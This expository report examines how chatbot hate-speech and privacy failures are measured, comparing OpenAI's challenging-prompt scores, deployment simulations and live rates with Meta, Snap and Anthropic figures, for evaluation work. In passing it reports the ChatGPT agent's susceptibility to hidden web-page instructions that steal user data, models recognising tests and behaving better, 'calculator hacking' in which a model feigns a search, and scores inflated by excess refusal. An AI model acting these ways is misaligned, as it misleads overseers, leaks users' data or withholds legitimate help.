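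Importance sampling goes further by giving each item its own chance of selection. Pinterest's system makes this chance proportional to a post's views multiplied by its risk score, then weights each selected post to correct for the bias. Over a year of daily use, this put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as choosing by views alone. Dobi and colleagues also found in a simulation that relying too heavily on the risk score makes the estimate less precise. Using the unmodified score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, but using its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the unmodified score, because a few unlikely selections then had very large weights.

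*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026), a paper from Amazon, combines stratified sampling with importance sampling and tests the methods on six datasets, none of them about hate. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits, the combination had about a ninth of the squared error of random sampling. On breast cancer data, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the classifier's scores were a poor guide, while the combination did better. On another set of digits, importance sampling alone beat the combination. An operator unsure of its classifier's scores should probably start with the combination.

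Ordinary samples are too small to reliably catch the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. They suggest stratified sampling as a future remedy but did not use it for their published rates.

### Whose conversations get counted

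A rate describes only the traffic the operator could sample. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying information before the analysis. The researchers excluded Temporary Chats, employees' chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex, and the API that outside developers use to build their own bots. For technical reasons, they also excluded conversations with file attachments.

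These exclusions are mostly good for privacy, but they limit what the rates cover. People may choose a Temporary Chat for subjects they want to keep private. Attachments include CVs, contracts and medical letters, which contain a lot of personal data. Leaving out the API excludes many customer-service and companion bots, whose operators write their own instructions and attract different users. It is hard to guess whether these exclusions raise or lower the measured rate of hate speech, but the excluded chats probably carry a higher risk of privacy intrusion than the included ones.

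Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made similar exclusions when it let three outside research groups study its users' conversations in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the samples, each of about 250,000 conversations, excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. Both companies' studies therefore give the public little evidence about business use.

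### Monitoring privacy without reading private chats

A person or a program has to examine a conversation to find out whether a bot revealed somebody's address in it. Monitoring for privacy failures therefore uses private data in a new way and often copies it. False alarms make this worse. In the worked example, reviewers who checked every flag would read about 27 harmless turns for each hateful one, and some of the harmless turns would come from conversations about illness, debt or divorce.

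Akpinar and colleagues propose measuring only the chatbot's replies and avoiding routine human review of live chats. Developers would instead validate their detectors on synthetic conversations and outside datasets. The operator would encrypt the results, restrict access to them, delete them once they were no longer needed, and never use them to judge individual users.

Checking only the bot's replies works better for some failures than for others. A check for needless questions can often work without the user's messages, but a check for yea-saying needs them, as does a check for whether the user supplied the address in a reply. Replies can also contain personal data, because bots often repeat what users tell them.

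An operator that never reads its own traffic is also unlikely to notice an error in its detector's false-positive rate. In the example, an error of 0.04 percentage points was enough to double the estimate. Akpinar and colleagues caution against assuming that a detector's calibration on test data will carry over to live traffic. As a reasonable compromise, people could read a small random sample of messages from consenting users, after software has replaced names and numbers with labels such as "third person's home address". Reviewers could still judge many privacy failures from the labelled messages.

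Some companies have a language model read chats and show staff only summaries of large groups of them. *Clio* (2024) introduced Anthropic's tool for this, now called Anthropic Insights, which the company uses to study how people use Claude and to look for abuse. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, which protects individuals but could hide a rare failure that affected only a few people.

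The summaries can also mislead, and Anthropic says errors are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying conversations. It warns that a model asked what went wrong in each conversation will report a problem in every one, however trivial. The question needs a "nothing notable" option, or the resulting rate will be far too high. The outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

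Researchers and Anthropic disagree about how private such summaries are. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found that this kind of system can leak personal details despite layers of informal protection. Anthropic commissioned an audit from Imperial College London, whose team could not identify any user from the published summaries. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit considered too narrow a range of adversaries, while Anthropic regards the kind they have in mind as impractical.

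Differential privacy offers a formal guarantee instead. It adds random noise to published totals, so that adding or removing any one conversation barely changes the likely results. *Urania* (2025) applies it to summaries of chatbot use. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google already runs. A language model processes the data inside sealed hardware that even Google cannot inspect, and the system releases only noisy totals. The guarantee currently protects each upload separately, so it is weaker for people who send many. The system also does not yet prevent leaks through indirect signals such as processing time.

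The noise matters most for rare failures. A parameter called epsilon sets its size, and smaller values add more noise and give more privacy. With the usual method for publishing a single count, the noisy result falls within about 3/epsilon of the true number 95% of the time. If 39 conversations contained hate, that range would be 36 to 42 with an epsilon of 1, and −36 to 114 with an epsilon of 0.04. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), a study of requests for AI images, kept its total epsilon to at most 0.04 and reports that the noise ruled out precise comparisons of wording between types of use. The noise does not grow with traffic, so a service with millions of conversations can have strong privacy and still measure its hate rate well, but a small shop's bot with two or three failures a month cannot do both.

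## Tests before release and what they predict

Developers can't measure a chatbot's failure rate from logs until people have used it, so they also test new models before release. For hate speech, OpenAI publishes a score on deliberately difficult conversations and a forecast of prevalence. It used to publish a score for personal data too, but its forecasting research doesn't cover that subject.

### How challenging-prompt tests work

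OpenAI reports its results in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. Its older "standard" test checked whether a model would comply with requests for prohibited content, and by 2025 OpenAI's models almost never did. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use other software, scored a perfect 1.000 in every category except the two for personal data, where it scored 0.996 and 0.988. Because a test that every model passes can't show whether a new model is better or worse than the last, OpenAI introduced a harder test and said it would soon stop publishing the old one.

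The harder test uses conversations that represent difficult cases from real traffic, especially ones that OpenAI's existing models handled badly. These conversations are in several languages and often have many turns. The new model writes a reply to each one, and a grader judges whether the reply breaks OpenAI's policy. The score is the share of replies that don't break the policy, so the agent's 0.926 for non-violent hate means 7.4% of its replies broke it. OpenAI says in its recent cards that it tests the model alone, without the filters and other safeguards used in ChatGPT.

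OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the model failed 5.7% of the hate test, roughly 150 times the rate OpenAI's researchers later measured in live traffic. OpenAI chooses hard cases for the test, so the failure rate is a poor guide to ordinary use.

A model can also score higher by refusing more often, and one that refused every request would score 1.000. For this reason, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares safety on harmful requests with helpfulness on legitimate ones. It warns that GPT-6 Luna, a small model, may score well against jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training) partly because it refuses more in general. An operator choosing a model should therefore look for a measure of over-refusal as well as a hate score.

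### Scores for hate and personal data

The table combines the agent's scores with those in three later OpenAI cards: *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2; *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026); and an August update, *GPT-5.6* (2026). "Thinking" models reason at length before they answer, while "Instant" models answer quickly.

| Date of card | Model | Hate | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
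| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 0.926 (non-violent), 0.891 (threatening) | 0.932 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.923 | 0.966 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.802 | 1.000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.868 | Not listed |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.982 | Not listed |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.965 | Not listed |

In September 2026, OpenAI renamed the measure "safe completion rate" and reported that GPT-6 Astra performed on par with or better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all its safety evaluations.

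OpenAI investigated GPT-5.5's apparent drop to 0.868 and traced it to requests to translate text that contained prohibited content. Its policy allows such translations, so the drop came from an error in grading rather than a failure by the model.

### Why the scores do not form a trend

The sharp improvement that the hate column seems to show in 2026 is uncertain, because OpenAI often retests older models for comparison and their scores change from card to card. This table shows the scores of four Instant models from the December 2025 card, a March 2026 table that OpenAI published for GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026), and the August update.

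| Model | December 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.897 | 0.959 | 0.923 | – |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.802 | 0.851 | 0.852 | – |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | – | 0.868 | 0.904 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | – | – | 0.827 | 1.000 |

GPT-5.5 Instant had the lowest hate score of the four models in its own card, but a perfect 1.000 in the August card three months later. The August card lists the model's later updates separately, so the perfect score apparently belongs to the original version. If so, most of the change must come from the test. OpenAI warns in the August card against comparing scores across cards, because its policies, graders and datasets all change. It also ran the August tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings, to match how most people use them.

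In May, OpenAI also said it was merging its hate and harassment tests to remove overlaps. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) repeated the note about the merger, but its hate scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking were identical to those in the April card, which still reported harassment separately. Only GPT-5.5's score changed, from 0.868 to 1.000. The row of hate scores may therefore mix results from two versions of the test.

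The hate test also seems to be small. The score tables don't give its size, but one failure in 57 conversations would produce Sol's August score of 0.982, and two would produce Luna's 0.965. With only 57 conversations, the 95% interval for Sol's failure rate would run from nearly zero to about 9%. In May, OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between GPT-5.3 Instant's 0.904 and GPT-5.5 Instant's 0.827, as one would expect from a small test.

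The scores are therefore best for comparing models within one card, and only when the gap is large. An operator that wants to follow a trend would need to retest each model with the same conversations and the same grader.

### The missing personal-data score

GPT-5.2's card is the last of these to list a score for personal data. The March table for GPT-5.3 Instant omits the category, as do the cards for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 Instant and both versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI gives no reason in their sections on prohibited content, although in the May card it explained the merger of hate with harassment and the renaming of "violence" as "gore".

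One possible reason is that the test had become too easy, since GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.2 Instant both scored 1.000. But GPT-5.2 Thinking still failed some of it, scoring 0.966. The personal-data score was also no more stable than the hate score. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 1.000 in the table OpenAI published at the model's launch, then 0.931 in the GPT-5.2 card a month later.

The ChatGPT agent card also reports that the agent correctly refused 98.5% of privacy-invasive tasks. OpenAI had instructed it not to research or infer personal data that people strongly expect to remain private. The agent also passed all eight tasks that tested whether it would share sensitive data by mistake, but eight tasks are too few to rule out even a 30% failure rate.

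The agent did worse when an attacker tried to steal data. In these tests, a web page contained hidden instructions to send the user's information elsewhere. The agent resisted 78% of attacks on data already in the conversation and 67% of those that required it to fetch the data first. The finished product had additional protections, and OpenAI's models have since become much harder to manipulate. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden-instruction attacks in a different test that was not limited to data theft.

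All these tests cover how a model handles personal data or requests for it, but none measures how often a chatbot asks its users for information it doesn't need.

### Deployment simulation step by step

Deployment simulation forecasts prevalence by having a new model answer a representative sample of past conversations. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. The developer randomly selects user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes everything after it.
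2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to live use.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for types of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The developer fixes the grader's instructions for each category and grades the replies. The share that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on live traffic and compares the results with the forecast.

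Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for some jokes, then for one about a particular nationality. The simulation would keep the conversation up to that request, discard GPT-5.2's joke, and have GPT-5.4 answer instead. Most of the sampled conversations would be about everyday topics such as recipes and homework, so the method can estimate how often hate occurs in ordinary use.

Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave unusually well. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it classified at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, and 5.4% of real ones. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones. However, the conventional tests mostly covered coding, mathematics and deception. The hate test is based on real conversations, so it may be harder for models to recognise.

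The simulation generates only one reply per conversation, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. If a new model gradually encouraged a hateful user over ten turns, the simulation could miss much of the effect. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but their estimates did not meaningfully improve.

Their 20 categories include hate and harassment but nothing on privacy. OpenAI's version of the method would work poorly for some privacy failures, because software first removes identifying details from the conversations. For example, a model can't look up a neighbour whose name is missing. The method should work better for intrusive questions, since a grader can recognise an unnecessary request for a date of birth without seeing any real personal data.

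### How accurate the simulations were

Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with outcomes for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In nine categories of prohibited content, they could also compare the simulation with challenging-prompt scores. A live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

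The challenging prompts gave six wrong predictions, three of them for extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism prompts, so the scores predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of the 10 remaining cases and the challenging prompts in 7. Including small changes also narrows the gap, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

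For hate, both methods predicted the direction correctly for all three releases. For harassment, the challenging prompts were right for all three and the simulation for two. An operator concerned only with offensive content would therefore have learned as much about direction from the challenging prompts, which take fewer resources to run. The simulation's main advantage is that it estimates a rate directly, whereas a challenging-prompt score has to be converted into one.

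A simpler forecast is that rates won't change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average error was slightly larger by the researchers' measure. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many respects, while the simulation introduced some bias. Nobody knows before release which rates will change, so a developer can't use the simulation for those and assume no change for the rest.

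The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 1.75 across the three models. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors seem to come from differences between the simulated and live environments. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

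The choice of past conversations also affects the forecasts. Rates for a single model often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next, although changes to OpenAI's instructions during those weeks may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period, and now think the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts.

The researchers registered their predictions in March 2026, improved the simulation method after GPT-5.4's release, and filed new predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. If the simulation and the challenging prompts were equally good, the simulation would show an advantage as large as the one in the March predictions about 13% of the time by chance. For the April predictions, the figure was 0.6%, but it rose to 4.7% when the team corrected an error that had made the challenging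 prompts look worse than they were. This is moderate evidence that the simulation estimates rates better, and it comes from only nine categories and one release.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

OpenAI published its first forecasts of this kind in the GPT-5.4 card on 5 March 2026. It predicted that 99.9799% of replies would be free of hate and 99.9534% free of harassment, or 20.1 and 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. The table compares these forecasts with later estimates and with the rates that Williams and colleagues measured after release.

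| Violations per 100,000 replies | Hate | Harassment |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast in the card, March 2026 | 20.1 | 46.6 |
| Revised simulation, April 2026 | 25.1 | 36.5 |
| Estimate from challenging prompts | 18.6 | 47.6 |
| No change from GPT-5.2 | 17.9 | 56.0 |
| Measured after release | 39.0 | 63.4 |

All four estimates were too low in both categories. The revised simulation came closest for hate but was furthest off for harassment, where assuming no change worked best. The estimates from challenging prompts are weakly supported because the researchers had only three earlier models for working out how test scores relate to live rates.

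OpenAI also wrongly predicted in the card that the rates of hate and harassment would fall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Hate more than doubled, and harassment rose slightly. Rates moved in the predicted direction in only four of the card's 11 categories of prohibited content, and were higher than forecast in ten. OpenAI had expected live rates to be lower than its forecasts because ChatGPT has safeguards that the test left out.

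This comparison is somewhat unfair to the card because OpenAI changed how it measured the rates between the card and the later study. The card put GPT-5.2's hate rate at 27.1 per 100,000, while the study put it at 17.8. The revised simulation predicted that the hate rate would rise. Still, a reader of the card in March would have expected the new model to produce less hate than the last one.

OpenAI described the forecasts mainly as a check for very large increases. They may be adequate for that, since the measured hate rate was within a factor of two of the card's forecast. They are less useful for telling whether a new model is slightly better or worse.

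In the next card, in April, OpenAI predicted that about 56 in every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break the harassment policy, and acknowledged that its estimates sometimes had significant biases. Nobody can properly check the card's forecasts, because by July OpenAI had changed its method so much that it considered a fair comparison with GPT-5.5's live rates infeasible.

The July card forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 56. Nearly all of this drop must come from the new method rather than an improvement in the model, because the same card found no significant change in harassment between simulations of GPT-5.5 and Sol.

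The July card also reports a median error of 1.2 times, which is not directly comparable with the earlier average of 1.75. OpenAI obtained the new figure by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations and comparing the result with its live rates. This tests how faithfully the simulation reproduces live conditions. Forecasting a new model is harder, because people may use it differently.

### Audits using public conversations

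Outside researchers can run a similar simulation on WildChat's public conversations, which date from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 WildChat conversations, had each of five OpenAI models write a new final reply, and used a GPT-5 grader to check the replies for 19 kinds of failure. They then compared the failure rates with those in OpenAI's own traffic.

The WildChat estimates differed from the live rate by a factor of roughly three on average. In a closely related analysis of three models by Williams and colleagues, the average factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for simulations based on recent ChatGPT conversations. Single estimates can be much further off. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% fell within a factor of about 11 of the live rate, so a WildChat estimate of 30 hateful replies per 100,000 would be compatible with a live rate of about 3 to 330.

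WildChat is somewhat better for comparing models than for estimating failure rates. When Williams and colleagues used it to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure, the predictions were correct 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This advantage is modest, so a small difference between two models isn't enough for an auditor to call one safer than the other.

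Hate should be one of the easier failures for outsiders to measure. Companies usually keep a model's full written reasoning private, which makes deception harder to detect, but OpenAI's graders don't use that reasoning to judge prohibited content. WildChat's largest errors were in categories linked to long tasks with software tools, and hate is not one of them. But about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so an audit would probably miss hate that builds up over a long exchange.

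The method also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts each, and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to identify any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also appeared in a ranking based on Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations, and the two methods ranked those 11 in almost the same order.

This ranking is weak evidence about hate speech, because the grader counted every kind of problem, and at GPT-5.4's live rate, 10,000 replies would contain only about four hateful ones. An OpenAI grader might also favour OpenAI's models, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge. They got nearly the same order with a second grader, but it was also from OpenAI.

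An operator that plans to switch models could run a simulation on its own logs, which would represent its users better than WildChat does. This would be especially useful for companion and customer-service bots, because neither WildChat nor OpenAI's published forecasts cover their conversations. The operator would need permission to reuse the chats and should remove personal details before sending them to a new provider.

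Small operators may have too few conversations for this kind of test. A shop that replayed 5,000 conversations would expect about two hateful replies at GPT-5.4's live rate, so it could notice a tenfold increase but could hardly distinguish a doubling from chance variation. Small operators could also replay difficult conversations from their own logs. This would find more failures per reply but would not show how common they are in ordinary use.

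## Rates measured in live use

To check their forecasts, Williams and colleagues measured how often four OpenAI models broke the company's content policies in ChatGPT. The table gives violations per 100,000 assistant turns. All four are "Thinking" models, so the rates don't cover the faster Instant models.

| Model | Period | Conversations | Hate | Harassment | Extremism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
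| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | about 200,000 | 11.4 | 32.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | about 200,000 | 38.0 | 70.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | about 200,000 | 17.8 | 56.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | about 700,000 | 39.0 | 63.4 | 4.6 |

Harassment here excludes anything that counts as hate, and extremism covers praise, propaganda, recruitment or help for extremist causes. For GPT-5.4, hate and harassment together make up about 102 per 100,000 replies, or about one in 1,000, if no reply counts as both.

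To produce these figures, GPT-5 Thinking graded only the last reply in each sampled conversation. The sample came from a filtered part of ChatGPT's traffic, which leaves out business customers and chats with attachments, among others. According to Sheahan and Carroll, the live rates reflect the whole deployed system, including its safeguards, not just the model.

OpenAI has not corrected the rates for the grader's mistakes. The grader flagged 11.4 of every 100,000 GPT-5 replies for hate, so if it wrongly flags every model's replies equally often, no more than about 11 of the 39 GPT-5.4 replies flagged per 100,000 are false alarms. That assumption could fail if, for example, people asked GPT-5.4 for more translations of hateful text, which OpenAI's graders have wrongly marked as violations before. The grader may also miss some hateful replies, which would make the true rates higher.

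Chance doesn't explain the large changes in the rate of hateful replies. At 11.4 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 contains about 23 hateful replies, and the 95% interval is roughly 7 to 17 per 100,000. For GPT-5.4, the interval is about 34 to 44. The rise in harassment from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 could be chance. The extremism rates are much less certain, since GPT-5.1's is based on about four replies and GPT-5.2's on about two. GPT-5's rate of 0.1 per 100,000 would mean only 0.2 replies in a sample of 200,000, so its sample was presumably larger than the paper's rounded figure.

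Even a rate as low as GPT-5.4's 0.039% produces many hateful replies in a service as heavily used as ChatGPT. A billion replies at that rate would include 390,000 that the grader labeled hateful. This figure is only an illustration, because two weeks of filtered traffic can't support an estimate for ChatGPT as a whole.

The rates are also out of date. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists documents for several GPT-6 models, the latest from late October 2026 or later. OpenAI says it still monitors the categories in its challenging-prompt tests after launch, so it probably has newer figures for hate. Its harassment figures for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are forecasts, not live rates.

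### What moved the rates

The hate rate more than tripled from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, halved with GPT-5.2, and then doubled. The model, the conversations and OpenAI's instructions all changed during this time. Simulations help separate these causes because two models can answer the same conversations, or one model can answer two sets of conversations.

Williams and colleagues give a pair of simulated rates for each release. They don't label which conversations each rate comes from, but each pair appears to come from the same conversations with only the model changed. The table arranges the hate rates on that assumption.

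| Model writing the last reply | GPT-5's conversations | GPT-5.1's conversations | GPT-5.2's conversations | Live rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.2 | – | – | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.2 | 37.9 | – | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 27.6 | 14.3 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 25.1 | 39.0 |

The amount of hate speech clearly depends on the model. GPT-5.1 produced about 1.7 times as much as GPT-5 on GPT-5's conversations, and GPT-5.4 produced about 1.8 times as much as GPT-5.2 on GPT-5.2's conversations.

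The conversations seem to matter at least as much. GPT-5.1's rate nearly doubled, from 20.2 to 37.9, when it answered conversations from its own users instead of GPT-5's users. GPT-5.2's rate halved when it moved from GPT-5.1's conversations to its own. These are rough estimates, because each simulated rate probably comes from a few dozen replies, but they suggest that a live rate can double without any change in the model.

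One possible explanation is that people asked for more hateful content in November 2025 than in the months before or after. Another is that GPT-5.1 itself made the conversations worse. Its earlier replies remain in the simulated conversations, so if it went along with a bigoted joke and the user then asked for more, any model that took over would face a harder request. The published figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

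The simulation matches live use less well for harassment. On its own conversations, GPT-5.1 produced 34.2 violations per 100,000 in simulation but 70.4 in live use, so the simulation must have failed to reproduce something in the live system that roughly doubled the rate. Williams and colleagues suspect that most errors of this kind arose because they generated the simulated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed.

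While a model is in use, OpenAI also changes its system prompt, the instructions the model gets before each conversation. Williams and colleagues don't say which updates affected the rate of hate speech, or by how much.

For the typical category of prohibited content, rates varied more from week to week under a single model than between models, but this was not true of the categories with the largest changes. Hate was among the three categories, out of nine, that changed most at each release, so its rate may well have varied more between models than from week to week. The weekly comparison leaves out GPT-5.4 because two weeks of data are too few, so its rate of 39.0 could come from an unusual fortnight.

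### Early figures from Meta and Snap

Companies published a few live figures before OpenAI did. Meta put BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, on a public website for adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could give any reply a thumbs-down and choose a reason. Meta AI's launch post, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), reported that users had flagged 0.16% of replies as rude or inappropriate. A note added a few days later put the figure at 0.11%, based on feedback from a quarter of participants on 260,000 messages.

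Snap released My AI, a chatbot built with OpenAI's technology, to paying Snapchat subscribers in early 2023. Six weeks later, on 4 April, Snap's *Early Learnings from My AI and New Safety Enhancements* put the share of "non-conforming" replies at 0.01%. In the most common cases, the bot repeated inappropriate words from a user's question.

Snap defined non-conforming text as text that includes references to violence, sexually explicit terms, illegal drug use, bullying, hate speech and several other subjects. Taken literally, this would cover a summary of a war film, and films were among the most popular topics. A rate of one in 10,000 seems too low for such a broad definition, so Snap probably applied a narrower one in practice.

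Fifteen days later, Snap's *SPS 2023* (2023) announced that 99.5% of My AI's replies conformed to the company's guidelines. The remaining 0.5% is fifty times the earlier figure. Subscribers were sending nearly two million messages a day, so with one reply to each, the earlier rate would mean about 200 bad replies a day and the later one about 10,000. Snap didn't explain the difference. It may have applied a broader standard or used a better detector, or it may have loosely meant "nearly all" by 99.5%. Snap didn't report in either post how many replies it checked or how it judged them, so neither figure is reliable evidence.

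The next table converts these figures to the same unit as OpenAI's. It also includes two figures from *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), a later study of BlenderBot 3 by Meta's researchers.

| Chatbot | Date | What counted | Who judged | Per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | Launch post, August 2022 | Rude or inappropriate | Users | 160 |
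| BlenderBot 3 | Note added days later | Inappropriate | Users | 110 |
| BlenderBot 3 | August to November 2022 | Inappropriate | Users | 100 |
| BlenderBot 3 | August to November 2022 | Inappropriate | Paid raters | 1,100 |
| My AI | 4 April 2023 | "Non-conforming" language | Not stated | 10 |
| My AI | 19 April 2023 | Against Snap's guidelines | Not stated | 500 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | Hate only | Grader | 39 |

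Snap's figures for My AI can't be meaningfully compared with those for GPT-5.4, because Snap counted many things besides hate. Taken at face value, Snap's figure for 4 April 2023 would make My AI about four times better than GPT-5.4, and its figure for 19 April would make it thirteen times worse.

### Why user flags and labels can't be compared

Users flag replies that bother them enough to click, whereas a rater or grader assesses every reply in a sample, including those no user flagged. BlenderBot 3 is a good test of how much this difference matters because its user flags and paid raters' labels come from the same conversations.

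Xu and colleagues analysed 2.8 million BlenderBot replies from conversations that users had agreed to share. Users flagged 0.10% of them as inappropriate. Three paid raters judged each reply in a much smaller sample, and a majority rated 1.1% of those replies inappropriate.

The raters also checked 2,272 replies that users had flagged as inappropriate and judged 46% of them to be good, so at most 54% of the flags were correct by the raters' standard. Users therefore flagged at most about 5% of the replies that the raters would have called inappropriate (0.10% × 0.54, divided by 1.1%), although they may have reported some others under a different heading, such as "nonsensical".

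An operator can't reliably get the true rate by multiplying its user flags by eleven, because the factor isn't stable. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if Meta's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. About a quarter of conversations met this definition, even though users had agreed not to provoke the bot.

| | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
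|---|---|---|
| Replies flagged by users as inappropriate | 0.099% | 0.104% |
| Replies judged inappropriate by raters | 0.59% | 2.4% |
| Ratio | 6 | 23 |

The raters found four times as many inappropriate replies in the adversarial conversations, but users flagged almost the same share in both groups. People who set out to make a bot say something offensive have little reason to complain when it does. An operator that relied on flags would therefore see almost no difference between the two groups.

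Rates based on software labels instead of flags still aren't comparable if the software differs. When Zeng and colleagues looked for mistreatment of chatbots in 1.5 million user messages, their word list flagged 2.1% and OpenAI's moderation model flagged 1.1% for harassment or hate. Together, the two tools flagged 3.0%. After correcting for the false alarms they found in a sample, the researchers estimated that 0.9% were real mistreatment. The study covered users' messages, but the same problem would arise with a bot's replies.

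Of the older figures, the one from BlenderBot's raters is probably the most comparable to the new ones, since it also came from judging a sample of replies. The raters found 1,100 replies per 100,000 inappropriate for any reason. For GPT-5.4, the rates for all nine kinds of prohibited content that OpenAI compared, including sexual content and self-harm, add up to about 274 per 100,000. Chatbots have probably become less offensive since 2022, but we can't tell by how much because the standards and users were different.

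### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic's public figures mostly cover action against users. Its transparency page, updated in July (Anthropic, 2026), reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. It also made 15,079 reports of suspected child sexual abuse or exploitation to the US clearing house for such reports.

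These figures cannot be converted into a rate of hateful replies. A ban may follow one message or thousands. The company also bans people for using Claude from unsupported countries, and the page does not break bans down by reason. A rise in bans could mean more abuse, better detection or stricter enforcement, none of which would show how Claude replied.

The overview of Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers that check conversations for violations in real time, as well as monitoring of Claude's behaviour after release. Anthropic therefore probably has the data to calculate rates in live use, but neither the overview nor the transparency page gives one for hate speech or privacy intrusion.

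OpenAI has published live rates for a current chatbot. Google, xAI, Character.AI or Meta may have done so too, but the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic would not show this.

### The missing rate for privacy intrusion

None of the OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Snap documents discussed here gives a live rate for privacy intrusion. Another company may publish one, but if so, it is not well known. Sheahan and Carroll's list of 19 categories, published in June 2026, includes hate, harassment, extremism and even narrow faults such as calculator hacking, but has no category for asking for, inferring or revealing personal information.

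The older figures also have no separate category for privacy intrusion. Snap's list of non-conforming language doesn't mention personal data. BlenderBot's users could mark a reply as off-topic, nonsensical, rude, spam-like or "other", so someone who objected to an intrusive question would have had to choose "rude" or "other".

An operator can therefore compare its hate rate, at least loosely, with OpenAI's 11 to 39 per 100,000, but it has no outside figure for privacy failures. The missing rate is not evidence that such failures are rare, because these figures would not show it if GPT-5.4 had revealed a private address in one in every 1,000 replies.

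OpenAI has not explained why it has no privacy category. One possible reason is that it removes identifying details before grading, which hides many leaks from the grader. This explains only part of the gap, because a grader could still recognise unnecessary questions. Meta also removed identifying details before its raters read BlenderBot's conversations. Removing them can affect other categories too. In its April 2026 card, OpenAI suspected that the removal had caused false alarms for "fabricated facts" in its GPT-5.5 forecasts.

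The list may also follow earlier practice. Williams and colleagues took their categories of prohibited content from recent OpenAI system cards, including the GPT-5.4 card, which no longer included the personal-data score.

A third possibility is that privacy intrusion depends too much on context for a single rate. But OpenAI could avoid some of this difficulty by publishing a rate only for unnecessary questions.

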